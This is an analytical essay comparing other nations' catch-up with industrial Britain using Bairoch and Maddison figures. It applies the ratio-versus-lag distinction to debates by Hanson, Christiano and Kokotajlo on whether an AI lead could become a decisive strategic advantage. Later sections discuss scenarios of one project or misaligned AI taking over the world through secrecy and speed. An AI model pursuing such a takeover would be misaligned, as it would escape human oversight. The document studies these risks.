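# How fast other countries caught up with industrial Britain, and what that says about a lead in AI

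## Britain's industrial lead and three ways to measure it

The Industrial Revolution was the change from making goods by hand, mostly in homes and small workshops, to making them in factories with powered machinery. It began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. Belgium, France, Germany and the United States took up the new methods over the following hundred years, some much faster than others, and Japan joined them after Western powers forced it to open to trade in the 1850s. China, the Ottoman Empire and India had not caught up with Britain when the First World War began in 1914.

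Writers on artificial intelligence use this history because they disagree about a similar case, in which one company or country builds very capable AI systems before anyone else. Some expect the first developer's advantage to shrink, as Britain's did. Others think it could grow until nobody can challenge it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In a *multipolar outcome*, by contrast, several actors of comparable power check one another.

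Here, a *lead* is the advantage of the first country or developer over the next, and a *follower* is a country or developer that adopts a technology after the leader has put it to use. How quickly Britain's lead shrank depends a good deal on the measure, and sometimes one measure shows the lead shrinking while another shows it growing.

### What Britain had by 1850

Britain's industrial lead began in cotton. Between the 1760s and the 1780s British inventors produced the spinning jenny, the water frame, the mule and the power loom. By 1800 the United Kingdom had 3.4 million mechanical cotton spindles and the rest of the world had about 100,000 (Broadberry, Fremdling and Solar, *European Industry, 1700–1870*, 2008). In the mid-nineteenth century British factories still had more than half of the world's cotton spindles and power looms.

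Ironmakers had always smelted ore with charcoal, which is made from wood, but wood was running short. In 1709 Abraham Darby began running a blast furnace on coke, which is made from coal. His method spread slowly. Coke furnaces made only 20 per cent of the pig iron of England and Wales in 1755, and their share did not reach 90 per cent until 1790. Henry Cort's puddling and rolling process, patented in 1784, also let ironmakers use coal in the next stage, refining brittle pig iron into wrought iron that they could shape. Charcoal smelting still dominated in France and Germany in the 1840s.

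Coal also powered the steam engine. James Watt's engine of 1769 was nearly five times as fuel-efficient as the older Newcomen engine, which burned so much coal that it was worth using only at a mine. Watt's later transmission let the engine turn machinery as well as pump water. Britain mined 81 million tonnes of coal in 1860, more than twice as much as all other European countries together. Railways used steam engines too. Broadberry and colleagues cite an estimate that the social saving of the railways of England and Wales in 1865 (roughly, what it would have cost to do without them) was 6.4 to 11.4 per cent of GDP.

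Economic historians now see the changes listed above as gradual, though they once saw them as a sudden break. As late as 1830, water wheels supplied as much power as steam engines. Steam contributed about 0.02 percentage points of the 0.5 per cent annual growth in British output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and about 0.4 points of the 1.2 per cent between 1850 and 1870. The economic historian Mark Koyama, in a review that DeLong republished in *CROSSPOST*, cites the late Nick Crafts's estimate that total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and capital do not explain, rose by a modest 0.4 per cent a year from 1770 to 1850. The famous industries were growing very fast, but they were a small part of the economy.

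In 1871 Britain's lead over Germany in output per worker was much smaller in manufacturing than in the economy as a whole. Harley (2013) reports in *British and European Industrialization* that German output per worker was 93 per cent of the British level in manufacturing but only 60 per cent across the whole economy. German farming, at 56 per cent, accounts for much of the difference. For France, one reconstruction puts industrial output per worker 10 to 40 per cent above Britain's in the first half of the nineteenth century. Harley suspects that this overstates the French achievement, but he accepts that Britain had little or no lead on that measure.

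Britain had a far larger share of its workers in industry than France or Germany. Tilly's *Industrialization as an Historical Process* puts the industrial sector at 51 per cent of the British labour force in 1851, against 27 per cent in France in 1856 and 24 per cent in Germany in 1849. To catch up, a country therefore had to move millions of people off the land as well as learn to run the machines efficiently.

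### Ratio, gap and lag

A lead can be expressed as a *ratio* (the leader's level divided by the follower's), an *absolute gap* (the leader's level minus the follower's), or a *lag in years* (the time since the leader was at the follower's current level). *Catch-up* here means a fall in the ratio on some stated measure. The ratio is the natural choice for judging how badly the leader outmatches the follower today, and the lag for judging how long only the leader could do what the follower can do now.

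All three measures need a common scale. For industry, the usual one is Paul Bairoch's index, which estimates industrial output per person and sets Britain in 1900 at 100. Bairoch published it in "International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980" (*The Journal of European Economic History*, 1982). The figures below follow Macmillan's textbook *National and International Variations*, which omits Japan. "Britain" includes Ireland.

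| Year | Britain | Belgium | France | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 1800 | 16 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 1830 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 14 |
| 1860 | 64 | 28 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| 1880 | 87 | 43 | 28 | 25 | 38 |
| 1900 | 100 | 56 | 39 | 52 | 69 |
| 1913 | 115 | 88 | 59 | 85 | 126 |

In 1880 Germany stood at 25 and Britain at 87, so the ratio was about 3.5 and the gap was 62 points. Britain had stood at 25 in 1830, so the lag was 50 years. In most cases, Britain passed the follower's level between two of Bairoch's benchmark years, so this reference estimates the date by drawing a straight line between them. Belgium, for example, reached 28 in 1860. Britain rose from 25 in 1830 to 64 in 1860, or 1.3 points a year, so it passed 28 during 1832, about 28 years before Belgium. The next table repeats this calculation, which is this reference's own and not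 Bairoch's, for each follower.

| Follower | Measure | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Ratio | 2.29 | 2.02 | 1.79 | 1.31 |
| | Gap (points) | 36 | 44 | 44 | 27 |
| | Lag (years) | 28 | 36 | 46 | 31 |
| France | Ratio | 3.20 | 3.11 | 2.56 | 1.95 |
| | Gap (points) | 44 | 59 | 61 | 56 |
| | Lag (years) | 47 | 48 | 59 | 57 |
| Germany | Ratio | 4.27 | 3.48 | 1.92 | 1.35 |
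| | Gap (points) | 49 | 62 | 48 | 30 |
| | Lag (years) | 68 | 50 | 49 | 35 |
| United States | Ratio | 3.05 | 2.29 | 1.45 | 0.91 |
| | Gap (points) | 43 | 49 | 31 | −11 |
| | Lag (years) | 43 | 40 | 36 | ahead |

The ratio falls in every row and at every date, so by that measure all four countries were catching up throughout. The gap in index points and the lag in years did not always shrink. France's ratio fell from 3.2 to 1.95 between 1860 and 1913, yet it ended the period further behind Britain in both index points and years. Belgium's ratio fell from 2.3 to 1.3, while its lag rose from 28 years to 31, after a peak of 46 in 1900.

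### Why the ratio can fall while the lag grows

There is no contradiction here, only a leader that had slowed down. Suppose that the leader grows at a steady rate *g* and the follower is *T* years behind. The ratio between them is then

$$R = (1+g)^T$$

and the same ratio can come from a short lag behind a fast leader or a long lag behind a slow one. Britain's index grew by about 3.2 per cent a year from 1830 to 1860, by 1.5 per cent from 1860 to 1880, by 0.7 per cent from 1880 to 1900, and by 1.1 per cent from then until 1913.

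In 1860 Belgium was 28 years behind Britain. Britain had grown at roughly 3 per cent a year since 1832, so the formula gives a ratio of 1.03 to the power of 28, or 2.3. In 1913 Belgium was 31 years behind, but Britain had grown at only about 0.85 per cent a year since the middle of 1881, so the ratio was 1.0085 to the power of 31, or 1.3. The ratio fell even though Belgium was a few more years behind, because Britain was growing much more slowly.

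Germany shows the same thing between 1880 and 1900, when its ratio nearly halved, from 3.5 to 1.9, but its lag hardly changed. Germany climbed from 25 to 52 in those twenty years, which had taken Britain about 21 years from 1830. Germany was growing about as fast as Britain had at the same stage, and it gained on Britain because Britain had slowed down. After 1900 Germany reduced its lag again, as it had between 1860 and 1880, covering in 13 years what had taken Britain about 27.

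The formula also shows that when a leader speeds up, a follower can keep the same lag in time and still fall further behind in ratio, which is why it matters for AI. If the leader doubles its capability every year, a follower one year behind has half the leader's capability. If the leader's doubling time shortens to three months, the same one-year lag leaves the follower with a sixteenth. How far behind a developer is when it is "only a year behind" therefore depends heavily on how fast the leader is improving.

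The size of Britain's lead also depends on what is measured. In 1800 the United Kingdom had about 34 times as many cotton spindles as the rest of the world combined, but its industrial output per person on Bairoch's index was only 1.6 times Belgium's. Lags also vary widely between technologies. Spinners in England and Ireland took up the wet spinning of flax in the late 1820s, and spinners in France, Belgium and Germany began to do so ten or fifteen years later, in the late 1830s and early 1840s. The delay for coke-smelted iron was closer to seventy years. Charcoal had become marginal in England and Wales by 1790, but in France and Germany only in the 1860s. A country's lag on an index combines delays like these, so it doesn't measure how long it takes to copy a machine.

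### How far to trust Bairoch's figures

Bairoch's figures are approximate. Macmillan describes the data as "far from perfect" but as reflecting the basic trends. Broadberry and colleagues explain that Bairoch used two procedures. Where good indices of production existed, he could project backwards from the fairly solid comparisons of the late nineteenth century. Where they did not, he collected the output of key products for his benchmark years and weighted each by its importance in the value of production. Broadberry and colleagues find the way he combined the two "not wholly transparent", but they accept the results as a broad guide to orders of magnitude because these fit the rest of the historical literature, with one important exception.

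The exception is Britain itself before 1830. Bairoch relied on Walther Hoffmann's older index of British industrial production, which lacked data for some industries that together were about the size of cotton textiles. Harley explains that Hoffmann's method implicitly assumed these industries had shared cotton's exceptional growth, which they had not. Correcting this lowers the estimate of British industrial growth between 1750 and 1830, and since the 1830 level doesn't change, the 1750 level has to rise. On Bairoch's scale, Britain's figure rises from 10 to about 18 for 1750 and from 16 to about 19 for 1800.

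With this correction, Britain was already about twice as industrialized as Belgium or France in 1750, before any of the famous cotton machines, whereas on Bairoch's original figures the three were almost level. The correction also lengthens every lag that reaches back before 1830. For 1860, France's lag grows by about ten years and the American one by about seven. Germany's level in 1860, 15, is below the corrected British level for 1750, so its lag becomes more than 110 years instead of 68. The ratios for 1860 do not change, because they compare countries in the same year. From 1880 on, no lag in the table reaches back further than 1830, so those entries do not change either.

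Straight-line interpolation also adds some noise, again mostly in the early years, because one index point corresponds to about eight years of British growth before 1800 but less than one year between 1830 and 1860.

Bairoch argued that European living standards in the mid-eighteenth century were lower than those elsewhere. *A Comparison of Levels of GDP Per Capita in Developed and Developing Countries* (Maddison, 1983) instead supports the older view that Western countries were well ahead before their growth accelerated. This dispute is about living standards, so it bears on the industrial index only indirectly, but it is a reason for caution about the index's 1750 values for China (8) and India (7), which put both close to Western Europe.

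### What changes with GDP per person

GDP per person covers farming and services as well as industry. The standard long-run estimates come from Angus Maddison, and the Maddison Project continues his work. Tilly reprints the 1995 version for Europe, in 1990 dollars. The ratios and lags are this report's own calculations, using the same method as before.

| | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | Ratio, 1870 | Ratio, 1913 | Lag, 1870 | Lag, 1913 |
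|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1,707 | 3,191 | 4,921 | | | | |
| Netherlands | 1,821 | 2,753 | 4,049 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 15 | 22 |
| Belgium | 1,319 | 2,697 | 4,220 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 17 | 17 |
| France | 1,230 | 1,876 | 3,485 | 1.70 | 1.41 | 44 | 36 |
| Germany | 1,058 | 1,821 | 3,648 | 1.75 | 1.35 | 46 | 32 |

Britain's lead looks smaller on this measure, and it starts later. The Dutch were still richer than the British in 1820. They were also richer than the Belgians in 1870, though the Netherlands had industrialized very little. On Bairoch's figures, its industrial output per person in 1860 was well under half of Belgium's. A country could evidently be prosperous without industrializing as Britain had.

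Industrial output and GDP per person give almost the same result for Germany in 1913, with a ratio of 1.35 and a lag of a little over thirty years. France looks like a slow follower on industrial output but a respectable one on GDP per person. On industrial output, it was 57 years behind Britain in 1913 and had lost ground since 1860. On GDP per person, it was 36 years behind and had gained some ground since 1870.

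The date when the United States overtook Britain also varies. A straight line through Bairoch's figures puts it at about 1910. Koyama's summary of Crafts, in the review that DeLong republished, puts it in the late nineteenth century.

Part of the disagreement over France probably comes from what Bairoch counted. Broadberry and colleagues give industry's share of GDP around 1870 as 34 per cent in both the United Kingdom and France, 30 per cent in Belgium and 28 per cent in Germany. Multiplying those shares by GDP per person gives a crude second estimate of industrial output per person, in which Britain's was 1.3 times Belgium's, 1.7 times France's and 2.1 times Germany's. Bairoch's index, interpolated to 1870, gives ratios of 2.1, 3.1 and 3.8.

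The two estimates cover slightly different things. The national accounts include construction and food processing, in which Britain had no particular advantage. Bairoch's method relied on key products, and if those were mainly goods like cotton, iron and coal, it would have focused on the industries in which Britain was strongest. The multiplication also mixes two sets of prices, so its results are only approximate. Both estimates rank the countries in the same order, but the size of Britain's lead in 1870 remains uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

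## The view that technological leads leak away

Britain's industrial lead did not bring Belgium, France, Germany or the United States under British rule, and by 1913 the United States had overtaken Britain. Writers who expect a multipolar outcome from AI think this is what normally happens. In their view, a leader has to use and sell its technology to profit from it, others learn from what they see and buy, and the leader ends up as one strong power among several.

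The economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano have both argued for versions of this view. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) treats Christiano as Hanson's successor in making the case for gradual change. Hanson looks for a pattern in history, while Christiano reasons mostly from how companies develop and trade technology.

### Hanson's comparison of transitions

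Hanson divides the past into long periods of steady growth, separated by short transitions to a much faster rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years once they farmed. World output now doubles about every 15 years. He calls the transitions "singularities" and thinks machine intelligence could bring another.

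In *History of Transition Inequality* (June 2008), Hanson asked how much the first group to adopt each new way of growing gained over everyone else, measured mostly in descendants. The earliest gains were enormous. A probably tiny lineage of multicellular organisms came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. Much later, our ancestors went through bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand people gave rise to everyone now alive, and later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced the earlier ones.

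The first farmers did well too, but they did not replace everybody. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers seem to have supplied about 20 to 50 per cent of the later population. The rest came from the people already living there, who took up the invaders' techniques fast enough to survive.

Hanson treats Western Europe as the first mover in industry. It had about 18 per cent of the world's population in 1500 and has about 4 per cent today, but many descendants of its people live elsewhere. He doubts that more than half of the people now alive descend from the Western Europeans of 1500, so he puts their relative gain at less than a factor of 2.5. (Half divided by 18 per cent is about 2.8, but the slip doesn't affect his argument.) The first movers' advantage therefore shrank with each transition.

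The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he suggested three reasons for this. One is that if the first movers' head start lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, a shorter doubling time gives them fewer generations in which to outbreed their neighbours. With 25-year generations, each doubling took about 10,000 generations among hunter-gatherers and 36 among farmers, and it now takes less than one.

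Hanson also points to groups' ability to learn from each other. When they can't, a useful innovation spreads only as those who have it displace those who don't. Once they can, other groups adopt the innovation and survive. Finally, groups that depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. Hanson says Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more on outsiders. He therefore expects "only a moderate amount of inequality" in the next transition, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

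### What a count of descendants leaves out

Hanson concedes that Western Europeans gained more in GDP than in descendants. The difference can be large. A hypothetical region with 4 per cent of the world's people and five times the average income would produce 20 per cent of the world's output. People in rich countries also tend to have fewer children, so a count of descendants can miss most of what they gained from industry.

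One of Hanson's readers objected that the inequality that matters is inequality of power. Another pointed out that farming and industry are ideas, so nobody should expect their inventors' genes to spread with them. Hanson replied that he was arguing against a transition in which one group wipes out the rest. His figures support that narrower claim, and industry did bring a smaller advantage than farming if one counts descendants. But in the same discussion he accepted that inequality of wealth per person across the world was at an all-time high, mainly because the richest had become much richer while the poorest stayed near the minimum.

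Hanson's estimate also depends on which group counts as the first mover. A group that starts with 18 per cent of the world's population can multiply its share by at most 5.6, at which point it makes up the whole population. The first farmers were only some of the roughly 4 million people then alive, so their share had far more room to grow. Hanson chooses Western Europe because Britain's neighbours industrialized soon after it did. But the question for AI is usually about a single company or country, which is closer to Britain alone, and Hanson gives no figure for Britain. He also starts in 1500, more than 250 years before the spinning jenny, so his estimate includes the effects of European conquest in the Americas.

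Hanson has very few transitions to work with. He says in IEEE Spectrum that the next would be "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth", depending on how one counts. If the first movers' gains had nothing to do with when they lived, the gains from four transitions would still be in descending order one time in 24. The gains from farming and industry, the two for which he has reasonable population figures, would be in descending order half the time.

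In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts on the forum LessWrong, Holtz makes a similar complaint about a model of future growth transitions. He doubts that two transitions in human history show a regular series. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can just assume present growth will continue either, and that any forecast needs some model. That is a fair defence of using history, but it doesn't make a trend through three or four points more reliable.

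The argument therefore has to rest more on Hanson's reasons than on the trend, and not all of those reasons transfer easily to AI. He acknowledges that the argument from generations depends on how long a generation lasts, and people can copy a program far faster than they can raise a child. If copying an AI took a day and the economy doubled every month, a rate within the range he expects, a doubling would contain about 30 generations, nearly as many as in the farming era. As for learning from others, a commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* observed that people could easily reverse-engineer farming and industrial techniques, but a developer can keep an AI's code on its own server. The argument from interdependence looks stronger, at least while AI developers have to buy their chips and electricity from others.

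Hanson later qualified his forecast. In *Flexible Law Wins* he still thinks that inequality from these transitions has fallen over time, but he expects that "large inequalities will probably also occur" in the next one, because some places will adapt to it faster. He thinks the place where the technology originates will have only a modest advantage. Other factors should matter more, including the supply of key inputs, demand for the output and, perhaps most of all, laws that can change quickly. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has a related theory about how technology spreads within countries, which comes up below with Germany and the United States.

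### Christiano and the soft takeoff

*Takeoff* is the usual word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expects a *soft takeoff*, a continuous acceleration driven by AI and spread over many projects. *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* describes this as a steady build-up of investment and capability without huge jumps. In this scenario, weaker systems have already changed society and sped up economic growth by the time anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. In a *hard takeoff*, AGI itself brings sudden change.

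The comparison with the Industrial Revolution also comes from Christiano. Daniel Kokotajlo reports hearing him say that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", though Kokotajlo disputes the conclusion that many people draw from the comparison.

Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) turns the idea into a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles in 15 years, which means growth of a little under 5 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would require annual growth of 19 per cent, and doubling in one year would require 100 per cent. Christiano expects the world to spend some time at the intermediate speed, though Alexander reports that he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

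His main reason is that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build AI that is merely very powerful, and people will use it. He also thinks that small ideas with huge effects are rare in a large industry, where many people are already looking for improvements. Most progress takes a lot of work by many people, which makes it hard for one project to leap ahead.

The best-known objection concerns chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours but who have far less than a tenth of our technology. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for inventiveness, whereas AI developers will be trying to make useful systems at every stage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a hard takeoff, replies that evolution was not selecting humans to build nuclear plants either, yet a fairly small change in design gave them abilities general enough to do it. He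 sees no reason why AI research could not find a similar change. He also argues from business, asking where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth of Amazon. Neither man has much direct evidence, since human intelligence evolved only once.

Even if Christiano is right about growth, the outcome may not be multipolar, because world output could double smoothly over four years with a single company accounting for most of the growth. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* tries to reconstruct the missing step in his argument. The runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can resist it fairly effectively, and they will soon reach the leader's current level, although the leader will have moved on by then. His picture therefore depends on rivals being close to the leader, and the same page suggests that even he would expect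 a single winner if someone dropped an AI capable of improving itself into a world that had nothing comparable.

### Why a leader would share its technology

In a discussion with Kokotajlo, Christiano argues that a leader that kept its discoveries to itself to extend its lead would lose too much money. A company lets others use its technology because they pay for it, and it can spend the money on developing more. If it stops selling, it loses that income but still has to pay for computers, energy, data and other companies' private innovations. Competitors that keep trading will then grow faster. He thinks this would be true even if every innovation were public, because a developer would still need physical capital.

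Whether a lead in AI lasts depends a lot on where progress comes from. Christiano thinks it comes mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, which a company has to buy. Kokotajlo gives more weight to a small number of exceptional researchers talking to one another. Christiano accepts that if such people did drive progress, a well-coordinated cartel of them could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

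A company can also sell a product without giving away the knowledge of how to make it. Wei Dai, who took part in the same discussion, pointed out that Google sells access to its search engine without revealing its algorithms, and that an AI company could do the same. Hanson, too, assumed in IEEE Spectrum that "strong security" would prevent bootleg copies of machine minds. In that case, trade would still spread the benefits of AI and might make customers richer, but it wouldn't necessarily make them rivals.

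Christiano also argues from how small AI projects are relative to the world economy. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would already need a large fraction of the world's spending, and at that point he would call it a coalition of states. In 2019 DeepMind, a leading AI company, was losing about a billion dollars a year, or roughly one part in 100,000 of world output. A project that small would have to double about 17 times to match the world economy. This argument gets weaker as AI developers grow.

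This view does not apply to large countries, as Christiano acknowledges. He agrees that a great power could plausibly gain enough of a technological lead to win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen over shorter periods as progress speeds up. That limits his claim to companies and other small actors. Britain is an awkward precedent for it, because Britain was a major world power and so falls under his exception. He thinks a company is unlikely to gain such a lead, but a government that took over its leading AI company would also fall under the exception.

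He nevertheless said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he expected a long period with many states and economic powers before something like a strong world government emerged in the very long run.

### What this view needs to be true

For a lead to leak away, followers have to keep up as progress accelerates. Belgium was 28 years behind Britain in 1860. If everything had happened ten times as fast, that lag would have been just under three years, and at a hundred times the speed it would have been a little over three months. In both cases the ratio between leader and follower would have stayed at 2.3. But if invention speeds up and copying does not, the ratio grows very quickly. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying will not become 10 or 100 times faster.

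Rivals also have to get the technology in a form they can build on. Theft, publication, hiring and independent rediscovery would all give them that, but access to a finished product may not.

The lead also has to stay too small for the leader to dominate its peers while they catch up. Britain's lead over its neighbours stayed that small, even when Germany's industrial output per person was less than a quarter of Britain's. But by Hanson's own account, Western Europe gained substantially relative to outsiders, while Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. Similarly, several AI developers could keep one another in check and still leave most of the world far behind.

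## The view that a lead of months could be decisive

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of a soft takeoff, at least for the sake of argument, but drew a different conclusion. Kokotajlo is a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group. He kept Christiano's speed of 10 to 100 times that of the Industrial Revolution and still put the chance at 30 per cent or more that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world.

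His estimate is about the ability to take over, which a project might be too cautious or too ethical to use. He worried most that the leading project's AI would have different goals from its makers. He also thought a project with a well-behaved AI might use its power to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects.

A few months later he found a serious mistake in the argument. He had mixed up two ways of measuring a lead.

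### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo first compares military strength using the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about nine games in ten. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland and about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. More generally, he claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier.

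His evidence comes mostly from weapons. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, by which he means roughly that one new ship could have beaten all the old ones together. A fighter plane could keep shooting down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He also thinks that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in the way.

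Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and his ratings are guesses about hypothetical wars. One reader objected that the Germany of 1939, if moved to 1910, would soon have run out of fuel because the world could not yet supply what its army needed. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe first and used its industry. The same reader brought up Afghanistan, where the Americans suffered a political defeat even though their opponents' serious weapons mostly dated from a war that ended in 1989. Kokotajlo accepted the example but wasn't sure what lesson to draw from it.

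Kokotajlo must mean a lead in weapons and the industries behind them, because Britain did not dominate Germany in 1880, even though it was 50 years ahead on Bairoch's index.

He then converts industrial-era years into AI-era months. If progress runs ten times as fast, three years bring as much progress as 30 years did then. At a hundred times the speed, the same progress takes 0.3 years, or a little under four months. The table shows the reverse conversion, from a lead in AI to the industrial-era lead with the same amount of progress.

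| Lead in AI | At 10 times the speed | At 30 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 25 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 15 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 90 years | 300 years |

Kokotajlo's own illustration is more generous than this. He imagines that the leading AI companies, backed by huge investments or government money, "go quiet" early on, keeping their own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published research. The leader starts a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut the lead to six months midway through. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, they equal only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

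Equating a four-month lead in AI with a 30-year lead also assumes that putting research to use speeds up along with the research itself. A navy 30 years ahead has had 30 years to build its ships, but a developer four months ahead has only four months to turn better software into weapons, factories or political influence. If that still takes years, its rivals may catch up first. Another reader pointed out that a company 30 years ahead has much less of an advantage than a country 30 years ahead. A modern aircraft maker sent back in time might not be able to build its planes, because it relies on materials and parts that other companies make.

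### Why one project might keep its secrets

Kokotajlo says that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is fairly common in technology today, so what matters is whether a project could keep one. He expects leaks and successful spying to become only a bit more frequent than they are now, because the same sorts of people would still be working in the same sorts of companies and governments, on more or less the same internet. AI might make spying easier or harder, and he isn't particularly confident which. He gives the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had spies inside it and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

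Kokotajlo also thinks that the leader could go about five years without selling its technology, funded by investors, a parent company or a government. When Christiano objected that a project which refuses to trade will fall behind, Kokotajlo conceded that in a very fast-growing economy, the people who can afford to fund such a project one year may be much poorer than those who can afford it the next. But he suggested that a government could get round this by taxing the whole economy to pay for a secret project.

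If a 30-year lead would have been enough, we might expect someone to have built one in the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo answers that Britain tried to keep its technology at home but failed, because secrets are much harder to keep across a whole economy than within a single project. Foreigners had decades to steal from an entire country. In a soft takeoff, one company could hold the important ideas, and its rivals might have only a few years or months to get them.

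The followers could also unite and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder to organize in AI research than in trade, because he considers a few exceptional researchers so important. If a coalition did succeed, he would count it as another project that might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in months

Kokotajlo used a toy model to show why a project could take over the world without first innovating faster than everyone else combined. People had often told him that it couldn't. In the model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret, and it can use its own secrets plus everything public. Suppose there are 10,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secrets, and each of 50 rivals has 50. The rivals have 2,500 secrets between them, but each can use only 10,050 ideas, while the leader can use 10,100. If the leader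 also discovers secrets slightly faster than the next project, its lead keeps growing. The lead grows faster still if having more ideas makes it easier to find new ones.

The model is fine for measuring a lead in ideas, but the 3 to 0.3 years are a lead in clock time. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explains that he had treated the two as the same. The lead in clock time is how long the follower will need to get as many ideas as the leader has now. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, the follower gains the same number of ideas in a tenth of the time.

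A hypothetical example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Each year, outsiders publish 900 ideas that both projects can use. The leader discovers another 100 and the follower another 80, and both keep these secret. The leader is 980 ideas ahead, which is a lead of 12 months because the follower gains 980 ideas a year.

Now suppose that research everywhere becomes ten times as fast. The leader gains 10,000 ideas in the next year and the follower 9,800, so the lead grows from 980 ideas to 1,180. But at its new pace the follower needs about six weeks to gain 1,180 ideas. The last column of the table shows the case where the two projects share nothing and the follower goes through the same acceleration a year after the leader.

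| | Before | Ten times faster, ideas mostly public | Ten times faster, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in ideas | 980 | 1,180 | 9,800 |
| Lead in months | 12 | 1.4 | 12 |
| The same lead in years at the old pace | 1 | 1.2 | 10 |

Kokotajlo explains the difference with two cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. If nobody shares anything, each car speeds up on its own along the ramp. The gap in metres grows, but the front car is still three seconds ahead when both reach the motorway. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if 90 per cent of the front car's acceleration came from a strong wind that speeds up both cars at the same moment. Suppose the cars are 30 metres apart at 10 metres a second, and the wind alone takes them to 100 metres a second. They are still 30 metres apart, but the second car is now only 0.3 seconds behind.

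The same point takes one line of algebra. If the leader gains *a* ideas a year, the follower gains *b*, and the leader is *D* ideas ahead, then the lead in clock time and its growth each year are

$$T = \frac{D}{b}, \qquad \Delta T = \frac{a-b}{b}$$

Making both projects ten times as fast cuts the initial lead to a tenth, but the lead still grows by the same amount of clock time each year, about one week in the example. At that rate, the leader would need 44 years to get back to a 12-month lead.

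Kokotajlo could not assume that a three-year lead today would still be three years long once progress had sped up tenfold. He now thinks that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching one to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

One reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in years. In the example, thirty years at the old pace are worth 29,400 ideas to the follower, and so are three years at the new pace. The lead has grown only from 980 ideas to 1,180, so the leader is hardly any closer to dominance on either measure. Kokotajlo answered "maybe", and said it would help to have data showing that the years of lead needed for dominance had fallen as the number of ideas per year rose, but he didn't have any.

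### What survives the correction

Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that leads of that length are common enough. But he gave up the claim that the leader would probably keep its lead, which his original conclusion also depended on. He agreed with a reader that a soft takeoff *can* still produce a decisive strategic advantage, but he thought his corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite of that conclusion. The more projects the research is spread over, the harder it is for any of them to stay far ahead in clock time. His review gives no new figure to replace the 30 per cent.

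The review also gives a separate figure of 30 per cent, for a company's share of research. Kokotajlo suggests that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive strategic advantage. He doesn't show a calculation, but the formula above allows a rough one. Suppose that the leader keeps its 30 per cent secret, everyone can use the other 70, and the follower shares everything it discovers. The leader then gains 100 ideas for every 70 that the follower gains, which adds about five months to its lead each year. If progress is a hundred times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, the leader needs a lead of 0.3 years, which it can build from nothing in about eight months. If progress is only ten times as fast, it needs a three-year lead, which takes seven years to build. His suggestion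 is therefore plausible near the top of his range of speeds but doubtful near the bottom, unless the leader's extra ideas also speed up its own research.

The point about spies also still holds, though less strongly. Suppose a project makes 100 secret discoveries a year and each leaks after three years. At any time it has about 300 secrets. If it makes discoveries ten times as fast and leaks still take three years, it will eventually have 3,000. But its rivals are also moving ten times as fast, so 3,000 secrets give it the same lead in clock time as 300 did before. If leaks take a tenth as long, it still has about 300 secrets, and its lead in clock time shrinks.

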